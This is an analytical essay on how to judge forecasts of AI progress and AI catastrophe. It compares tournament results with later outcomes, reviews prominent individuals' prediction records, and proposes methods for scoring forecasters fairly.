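One sign of motivated inference is accepting a form of argument only when its conclusion is welcome. A sceptic who rejects predictions of doom because long arguments about the future usually fail should be just as wary of long arguments that AI will cure most diseases and make everyone rich. A proponent who distrusts investors' reassurances because they have money at stake should also discount the warnings of executives whose companies might gain from regulation. Rejecting one and accepting the other can be reasonable, but only if they differ in a relevant way besides their conclusions.

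Another form of motivated inference is refusing to let any evidence count against a belief. Lawfare quotes Amodei as saying that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Someone fails this standard if they say that an AI system's bad behaviour in a test shows it is dangerous and that its good behaviour shows it is hiding something. A sceptic makes the opposite mistake by treating years without an incident as proof of safety, and then an incident as proof that the safeguards caught it. Asking people beforehand what would change their minds, and by how much, makes both mistakes harder.

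Another useful check is whether someone has ever changed their mind against their own interests. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development and put safety ahead of growth "even at a cost". This is some evidence that their leaders are sincere, but a slowdown that binds every competitor hurts each company much less than slowing down alone, and it could protect whoever is ahead. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by six weeks is slightly stronger evidence, because its rivals didn't have to do the same. Two months earlier, Karpf had complained that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which would presumably have cost the company more. The best evidence of this kind would come from an investor who became worried and sold their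 AI shares, or a safety researcher who became less worried and gave up a grant.

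## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe yet, but many forecasts of AI progress can now be scored, and most of those were too low. This record alone does not show that sceptics have also underestimated the danger, although people who worry about AI often take it as a sign of this.

### The first results from the XPT

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored participants on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these were about tests of AI systems. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that occurred.

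| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier contest, in 2021, in which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters about the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest about 2023. But AI experts underestimated it even more in those years, so experts haven't always forecast their own field better than professional forecasters.

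Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' forecasts on AI may therefore have been more accurate partly because experts tend to expect a lot from their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

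Participants had some skill. A comparison group of educated members of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile in the tournament. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

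The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the short-run questions with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, the tournament's scores give no reason to prefer the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

Skill and worry could still be related, because luck affects scores on 38 questions and weakens any correlation. If only a tenth of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry would show up as about 0.13 (0.4 × √0.1), which is too small to tell from zero with about 160 people. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they could hide a link between worry and skill at forecasting AI in particular. More questions come due in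 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts made since 2025

The LEAP panel began forecasting in mid-2025, after three years of surprising progress, but its members still expected too little. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 thought the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts did underestimate progress, but by less than a five-year error suggests.

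The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon also went out of date quickly. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth survey, held in April and May 2026. The longest horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

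In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

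Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's, but often still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast that METR's time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, but his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of that year looked too high.

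Eight months earlier, a more worried group had done well at forecasting AI scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped to score the survey, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

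| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annual rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

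The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

Within this group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about AI benchmarks than people who expected them later. In the XPT, too, neither side of a larger disagreement was more accurate in its near-term forecasts.

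Some of the forecasters also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On average across seven questions, these ranges contained the answer about 77% of the time, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Other people have been far more overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure of, including one for how AI would rank in a programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow that at most half could turn out to be right.

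LEAP's members have raised their forecasts of AI's importance since their first survey. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, they forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The two groups now also agree closely about timing. Both give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. In the XPT, which defined advanced AI differently, superforecasters had put it 14 years later than experts did.

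### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers' predictions about AI had a poor reputation long before these surveys. Sarma and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that people tended to predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they made the prediction. The predicted date therefore kept getting later, which is a good reason to distrust such predictions. In recent years, though, the dates have mostly moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, the median date for machines taking over all human jobs moved from 2164 to 2116.

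Researchers' forecasts of particular milestones have varied in accuracy. In 2016, 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about seven years later and judged them "just right" overall. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that researchers surveyed in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, still thought AI was years away from writing a good high-school history essay.

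Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027.

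In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially to solve one, by 2030. Many who gave low forecasts started from a base rate, noting that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Those who gave high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. The base rate misled forecasters here because it came from attempts by people, and the question was about AI. A sceptic can fairly answer that one striking failure doesn't show that base rates are usually a bad guide to AI.

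Resolution rules also affect how these forecasts score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Formal validation of OpenAI's solution could take several years, and under this rule it can't count before September 2028. His 2% will probably earn an excellent score, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as his opinion of AI's mathematical ability.

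### Predictions that ran ahead of events

Some people expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows prominent public predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. Only one, gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
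- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Todd judged company leaders more favorably, but by a different standard. Todd found that things the leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. A ledger that checks only the date counts a prediction that came true a year late as a miss, just like one that never came true. It also draws on the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most of what these people say.

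*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a harder test because it gives dates for many developments. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and progress speeds up dramatically. The group estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, a development expected 12 months after publication would take 16. The group thinks it was right about the automation of coding in early 2026, but wrong to expect China's government to have merged the country's leading AI projects by the middle of that year. By one survey measure, the public has also paid less attention to AI than the scenario predicted. Revenue has grown faster than predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

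That is an impressive record for a scenario many people thought extreme. But its authors did the scoring themselves, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. The record also covers only the early part of the scenario. Matching the scenario's pace on coding and revenue is weak evidence for its claims about AI systems far more capable than people.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasts of AI use at work were also fairly close. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because the abilities improve quickly but regulations and physical obstacles slow companies in using them. The growth in revenue suggests that companies are putting AI to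 use faster than he and other forecasters expected, even if the effect hasn't yet shown up in national statistics.

### Why forecasters expected too little

Todd blames his early misses partly on averaging two trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or fall back to its earlier rate. Suppose a measure of AI's ability doubles every seven months on the slow trend and every four months on the fast one, so that in a year it grows 3.3-fold or eightfold. Someone who thinks the two trends equally likely might reasonably predict the average, about 5.6-fold growth. If the fast trend continues, they will underestimate progress on every question that depends on it.

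He also misread how benchmark scores rise. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, climbs steeply through the middle and flattens near 100%. On such a curve, the score itself doesn't grow steadily, but the odds of solving a problem do:

odds = score / (100% − score)

Suppose a system solves 2% of a test's problems, and two months later it solves about 4%. If the score keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 14% after one year and 26% after two. If the odds of solving a problem keep doubling every two months instead, the score follows an S-curve. The odds grow 64-fold in a year, from 1:49 to 64:49, so the score reaches 57% after one year and 99% after two.

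A forecaster who extends a trend has to choose where it starts. At the end of 2025, the best FrontierMath score was about 41%. Extending that year's growth in odds for another nine months gives about 90% if the growth is measured from the 2% that AI scored before o3, and about 55% if it is measured from the 24% that o3 scored. AI reached 94%, but it would have been reasonable to treat o3 as a one-off jump and forecast the lower figure.

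A third explanation is that there have been fewer independent misses than it seems. On each of the XPT's four AI tests, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the tests were independent, these ratios would multiply to a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. But general improvements in AI systems raised scores on all four. If the tests are counted as one, the factor is only about 2.5, the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities. Later forecasts of FrontierMath, time horizons and revenue are also linked, because they all depend heavily on whether the faster trend would last.

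### From faster progress to greater danger

Slow timelines mostly don't explain why forecasters gave low estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100, so even if they underestimated AI progress, it doesn't follow that they underestimated the risk. The median superforecaster on the LEAP panel already gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and raising that to 100% would multiply the estimated risk by only 1.25. If the risk is the same in every year after AGI arrives, moving its arrival from 2060 to 2035 increases the years at risk before 2100 from 40 to 65, which multiplies the risk by another 1.6. Together these changes would roughly double the XPT superforecasters' estimate, from 0.38% to just under 0.8%. Even when told to assume AGI by 2070, they gave a median of only 1%, far below the worried group's 20% in the 2023 debate study.

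When AGI arrives matters much more for forecasts about nearer dates. If AGI arrives in 2060, it can't cause a catastrophe by 2050, but if it arrives in 2035, it has 15 years to cause one. The XPT's superforecasters gave extinction from AI a 0.03% chance by 2050. Someone who now thinks these forecasters expected AI progress to take 25 years too long should instead use the chance they would have given for 2075, which would be closer to their figure for 2100. Forecasters' record of underestimating progress is therefore a good reason to distrust low estimates of risk for the next few decades if those estimates depended on AI arriving slowly.

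A much higher estimate for 2100 also requires believing that faster progress makes each year with advanced AI more dangerous. This is plausible, because researchers would have less time to learn to control such systems and governments would have less time to pass laws. The people Epoch AI scored also underestimated one dangerous ability. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. But that rating describes what a model could help someone do, not how often anyone does it. More capable AI can also help people find software flaws, develop vaccines and study how to make AI safe. Benchmark scores don't show whether these defences will improve as quickly as the dangers.

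The argument would also be stronger if people who were right about progress tended to be right about risk. An onlooker who began with even odds on whether the XPT's experts or its superforecasters understood AI better would put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1.7%, the average of the two groups' forecasts. A factor of 2.5 in the experts' favour would raise the onlooker's confidence in them to about 72% and the estimate to about 2.3%. Even the factor of 65 would raise the estimate only to the experts' own 3%. If skill at forecasting test scores is unrelated to skill at judging catastrophic risk, the estimate shouldn't change. The XPT's near-zero correlation doesn't support a link between the two skills, though it is too weak as evidence to rule one out.

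The small effects on GDP and employment that sceptics point to also don't show who is right about the danger, because both sides predicted them. Todd thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 but still expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

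## Judging an individual forecaster's record

Most people encounter the dispute over AI risk as a disagreement between well-known individuals. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, dismisses the idea. Most readers can't check either man's technical reasoning, so they have to decide whom to trust.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two rival experts. He listed five kinds of evidence:

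- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

### Arguments, agreement and credentials

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can tell too. Claims about how training shapes an AI system's aims are esoteric for most people, but a claim that governments changed their policies after Chernobyl is exoteric. Outsiders can therefore check parts of the exchange between Carlsmith and Soares. They can also notice if one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which Goldman counts as some evidence of greater expertise. Quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because a practised debater can give them without knowing much.

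Agreement from other experts is useful only if they would have noticed a mistake. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim, and a second expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, Y will agree with X whether the claim is true or false, so the agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y would follow X 80% of the time in either case. Suppose X's opinion triples the odds that the claim is true. An equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently would triple them again, to nine times the original odds, while a hundred blind followers would leave them at three times.

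This matters for AI because many worried people learned the arguments from the same few writers. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) names Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and popularising these arguments. Many of their readers judge the arguments for themselves, accepting some parts but rejecting Yudkowsky's near certainty. But a hundred of these readers still provide much less evidence than a hundred people who became worried independently. The same applies to sceptics who repeat what they heard from LeCun.

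Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have learned what those experts already believe. Credentials also don't settle the AI dispute, since Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and disagree about the risk of extinction.

A novice can more easily find out about experts' interests. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But knowing experts' interests helps a novice choose between two of them only when one has much more at stake than the other, and in the AI dispute both sides have a lot at stake.

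Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only experts could assess at first. Few people in 2001 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, even a novice who knows no astronomy can infer that they have expertise. Goldman admits that novices can seldom find the records they need. For AI they sometimes can, since several prominent people have been publishing predictions for decades.

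### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks Yudkowsky's arguments are well worth reading, but he objects to giving Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk more weight than the estimate of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Most of Garfinkel's evidence comes from Yudkowsky's old forecasts.

In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He was virtually certain that people would misuse it, and thought it powerful enough to destroy the planet. In 2001 he expected his small institute, which later became MIRI, to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute began a programming language, Flare, for this purpose. Neither the nanotechnology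 nor the AI arrived by the dates he gave.

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing an AI that could improve its own code. The AI would need little computing power and might soon transform the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and AI companies have since needed enormous amounts of both. But Hanson also erred badly in praising Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules, which now looks like a dead end.

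The nanotechnology forecast is the most relevant of these because, as in Yudkowsky's current forecast, a new technology would soon kill everyone unless something drastic prevented it. It is also the easiest to excuse, since he was only about 20. Garfinkel replies that Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject and helped to found an institute partly because of it. Yudkowsky has disowned his writing from before 2003, but Garfinkel says this was mainly because it overlooked the difficulty of making AI safe, not because of his poor forecasts.

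Garfinkel also complains that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the arguments still had large gaps. This is weaker evidence, because no outcome has shown that 50% was too high. A reader has to agree with Garfinkel about the arguments before counting the estimate as a mistake.

### Original ideas and reliable probabilities

Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. The examples can therefore show that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about important things, but not how often. He has also had successes. AI Forecast Ledger credits him with predicting AI's gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, which he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had bet on. Neither man had thought it likely, but Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%, so the result favours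 Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, gave two further replies in the comments under Garfinkel's post. In one, he said that Yudkowsky had recognised the importance of AI early and that the effective altruism movement had since moved strongly towards his views. By Goldman's test, this agreement is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's views, because the community learned from him. AI progress since then is better evidence, at least for his belief that AI was important.

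Ngo's other reply was that original thinkers make more mistakes, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People often have cleaner records because they never made a bold claim. This is a good reason not to ignore Yudkowsky, but it doesn't make his probabilities more accurate. Suppose a scientist proposes ten surprising theories, says she is 95% sure of each, and is right about three. Her colleagues should be eager to read her next paper, but should put the chance that its theory is right nearer to 30% than 95%.

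Garfinkel made the same distinction in his answer to Ngo. He didn't dispute that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but he denied that this was a reason to give Yudkowsky's probabilities unusual weight.

Ngo thought the exact probabilities rarely mattered, because halving Yudkowsky's confidence in his main claims would seldom change which AI safety projects deserve money. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at about 99.99%. At that figure, preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone would make a difference in only one future in 10,000, since AI would kill everyone in the rest. At 50%, it would make a difference in half of all futures, so the same work would be worth 5,000 times as much. A funder dividing money between AI and pandemics therefore needs to know how far to trust the estimate.

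Ngo also pointed out that people's probabilities are hard to compare, because some forecasters state what their own reasoning implies while others first adjust for the opinions of people they respect. Yudkowsky may do the first, which would make him look overconfident beside more deferential colleagues. If so, his number isn't meant as a final estimate, and listeners should make the adjustment themselves.

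### Hinton, Marcus and LeCun

Other prominent people also have mixed records. In 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger reports that the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and that a shortage remains. These figures test his advice, not his claim about performance, since a program might read scans better than a radiologist without being able to do the rest of the job. But following his advice would have worsened the shortage. This error is a reason to distrust his sense of how quickly AI replaces people, but it has little to do with whether people can control a system more capable than themselves.

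After the five years had passed, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Too much benefit of the doubt* that AI had not yet replaced any radiologists. He has often been right to doubt such confident predictions. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) said with high confidence that there would be no AGI that year, despite Elon Musk's claims. He also predicted that no AI system would solve more than four of the ten difficult tasks he had set in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judged that he was right about the tasks and that AI could perhaps do one of them. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that she scored, his was the only one she marked as fully correct.

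His larger claims have fared worse. In March 2022 he published an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and in April 2024 he wrote about evidence that language models were "reaching a point of diminishing returns", according to GISAXS's *Talk:AI predictions*. AI has since gone from failing almost every FrontierMath problem to solving almost all of them, and OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Anyone who took Marcus to mean that AI would soon stop improving was badly misled.

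His defenders can say he meant only that neural networks alone wouldn't reason reliably and would need help from conventional software. Today's AI agents do write and run programs to check their work, so he may have been partly right about the remedy. But if "hitting a wall" is compatible with the progress of the past four years, it wasn't a useful forecast.

Marcus's case also shows why scoring forecasters while a story is still unfolding is risky. In August 2025, after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *‘It’s almost tragic’* that a backlash was vindicating Marcus. Thirteen months later, the Navier–Stokes solution made that verdict look premature, at least about AI's abilities, though whether investors are paying too much for AI companies is a separate question.

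LeCun's record is similarly mixed. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake and said that most of the cake was learning from unlabelled data. Developers later trained large language models mainly in this way, by having them predict the next word of ordinary text. But in January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that text could never teach even a "GPT-5000" that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots that had learned mostly from text were correctly answering questions about such situations. Nobody can yet score LeCun's claim that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence. AI Forecast Ledger lists his prediction that human-level AI is about a decade away as pending.

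### A fair way to score a record

People who search a forecaster's record after the fact will find whichever they look for, mistakes or successes. A fair comparison therefore requires deciding several things in advance.

1. **Fix the sample.** A scorer might take every dated prediction in a person's books and blog between two dates, before looking at how any of them turned out. Forecasters can also do this themselves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, has reviewed the same set of dated predictions every year since he published them in January 2018, and promised to continue until 2050.
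2. **Settle the wording.** People who don't know the outcomes should decide what would count as right, and set aside any prediction that is too vague.
3. **Choose a baseline.** The forecaster should have to beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the current trend will continue.
4. **Separate the subjects.** Claims about what AI can do, how quickly people will adopt it, and whether it will cause a catastrophe should each get their own score.

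The choice of sample can reverse the result. Most of the predictions Taylor scored overestimated AI, but most participants in the surveys underestimated it. Taylor calls hers a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

Wording can matter even more. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions came true. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu scored those predictions as Kurzweil had worded them and got 7%. Marcus's seven predictions for 2024 included "modest" profits and "modest" lasting adoption by companies, and he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3. A scorer can test a word like "modest" by writing down the opposite prediction, such as "substantial" adoption, and asking what evidence would favour one over the other. If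 nobody can name such evidence, the prediction isn't worth scoring.

A baseline prevents people from getting credit for safe predictions. If Marcus had given "no AGI in 2025" a 99% chance and most researchers had given it 97%, the outcome would favour him over them by a factor of only 1.02. A baseline also shows how badly some bold predictions failed. In November 2024 Ed Zitron, a popular critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, so someone who had extended the trend would have done much better.

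Forecasters can be good at one subject and bad at another, so it matters to judge their record on each separately. Yudkowsky forecast AI's progress on the Math Olympiad better than Christiano did, but he was wrong about nanotechnology. Marcus doubts that current methods will lead to AGI, yet he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, so his record on AI's abilities doesn't show how well he judges its safety.

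Few people have made testable predictions about AI disasters. One exception is Brundage, who warned in 2025 that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive that year. Taylor marked this "likely false". But Brundage had predicted that AI would be able to cause such harm, and that ability could exist for some time before anyone used it.

### How little a short record proves

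Even after fair scoring, most individual records are too short to prove much. Suppose a commentator gets eight predictions right out of ten. An observer wants to know whether this person is usually right 80% of the time or only 60%. If the predictions are independent, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.6⁸ × 0.4²) ≈ 2.5

An observer who started with even odds should now be about 71% sure that the commentator is the better kind of forecaster. If only one commentator in ten is that good, the observer should be about 22% sure.

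Fame makes the problem worse. If 20 commentators are each right 60% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one will get eight or more predictions right out of ten. Journalists may then seek out that person as the one who predicted events correctly.

Getting 40 of 50 predictions right would be far stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 97 to 1. But predictions about AI often overlap. If the 50 came in ten groups of five, and the predictions in each group were either all right or all wrong, the ratio would still be only 2.5 to 1.

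### Public prediction ledgers

Several websites now keep public scores of AI predictions. They are useful for checking what people said and when, but their totals are little help in deciding whom to trust.

The five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September each came from a different person. A single miss is twice as likely from a forecaster who is right 60% of the time as from one who is right 80% of the time, and a single hit is 1.33 times as likely from the better forecaster. Marking entries only as hits or misses also hides how confident people were, which can give them too much credit or too much blame. The ledger counts the Olympiad medal as a hit for Yudkowsky, although he had put the chance as low as 16%. On Taylor's list, one forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor marked this false, but a well-calibrated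 forecaster would miss 40% of predictions made at 60%.

AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 56 predictions by three people who expect AI to have enormous effects, and uses AI to help judge them. Some of its verdicts are generous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that big technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, though it is unclear whether he meant each company or all of them together. The index marked this as confirmed by adding up the revenue of three entire cloud businesses, much of which has nothing to do with AI. It also treats some descriptions of the present as predictions, such as a statement that no major AI company has promised a specific share of its computing power to safety work.

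A much larger collection of claims avoids the problem of small numbers but has other problems. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (Dave Goldblatt, 2026) uses Claude and ChatGPT to extract and score 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. Many of the claims overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 2,218 independent tests. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, Goldblatt conceded that asking language models to judge claims about language models was circular, and that he had no clean answer. A reader there suggested giving less credit for true claims that Marcus had used to support a false one. That would help, because someone can correctly say a hundred times that chatbots make mistakes and still wrongly conclude that they won't improve.

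The State of AI Report (2026) comes closer to a fair procedure, because it publishes a fixed list of predictions each year and grades them the next. Of the ten predictions it made in 2025, it counted two as right, five partly right and three wrong, a success rate of 20%, or 45% if each partial success counts as half. The report also points out that a coin flip is the wrong baseline, because most of its predictions concern unlikely events. To show skill, it would need to publish a probability with each prediction and compare that probability with how often such events usually happen.

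## Whether skill on short-run questions carries over to long-run and rare events

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were resolved within months. Human extinction by 2100 is a more distant and much rarer event. Forecasters get no feedback on such predictions, and nobody has yet seen AI systems more capable than people at everything. Any of these differences could make a good short-run record a poor guide to skill on such questions. In the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions had no clear link with forecasts of extinction, so evidence on whether skill carries over has to come from elsewhere.

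### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The best evidence on long horizons comes from a few questions that Philip Tetlock added to an earlier study of political experts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

Thirteen people forecast in 1988 whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Four people in the first group and 11 in the second specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine in the second specialised in border disputes or civil wars. Both groups spent about a minute on each country.

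The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "no change" rule assigns every event a probability of 0%. The base-rate rule assigns every event the frequency at which such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | Share that happened | Specialists | Others | "No change" rule | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
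| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
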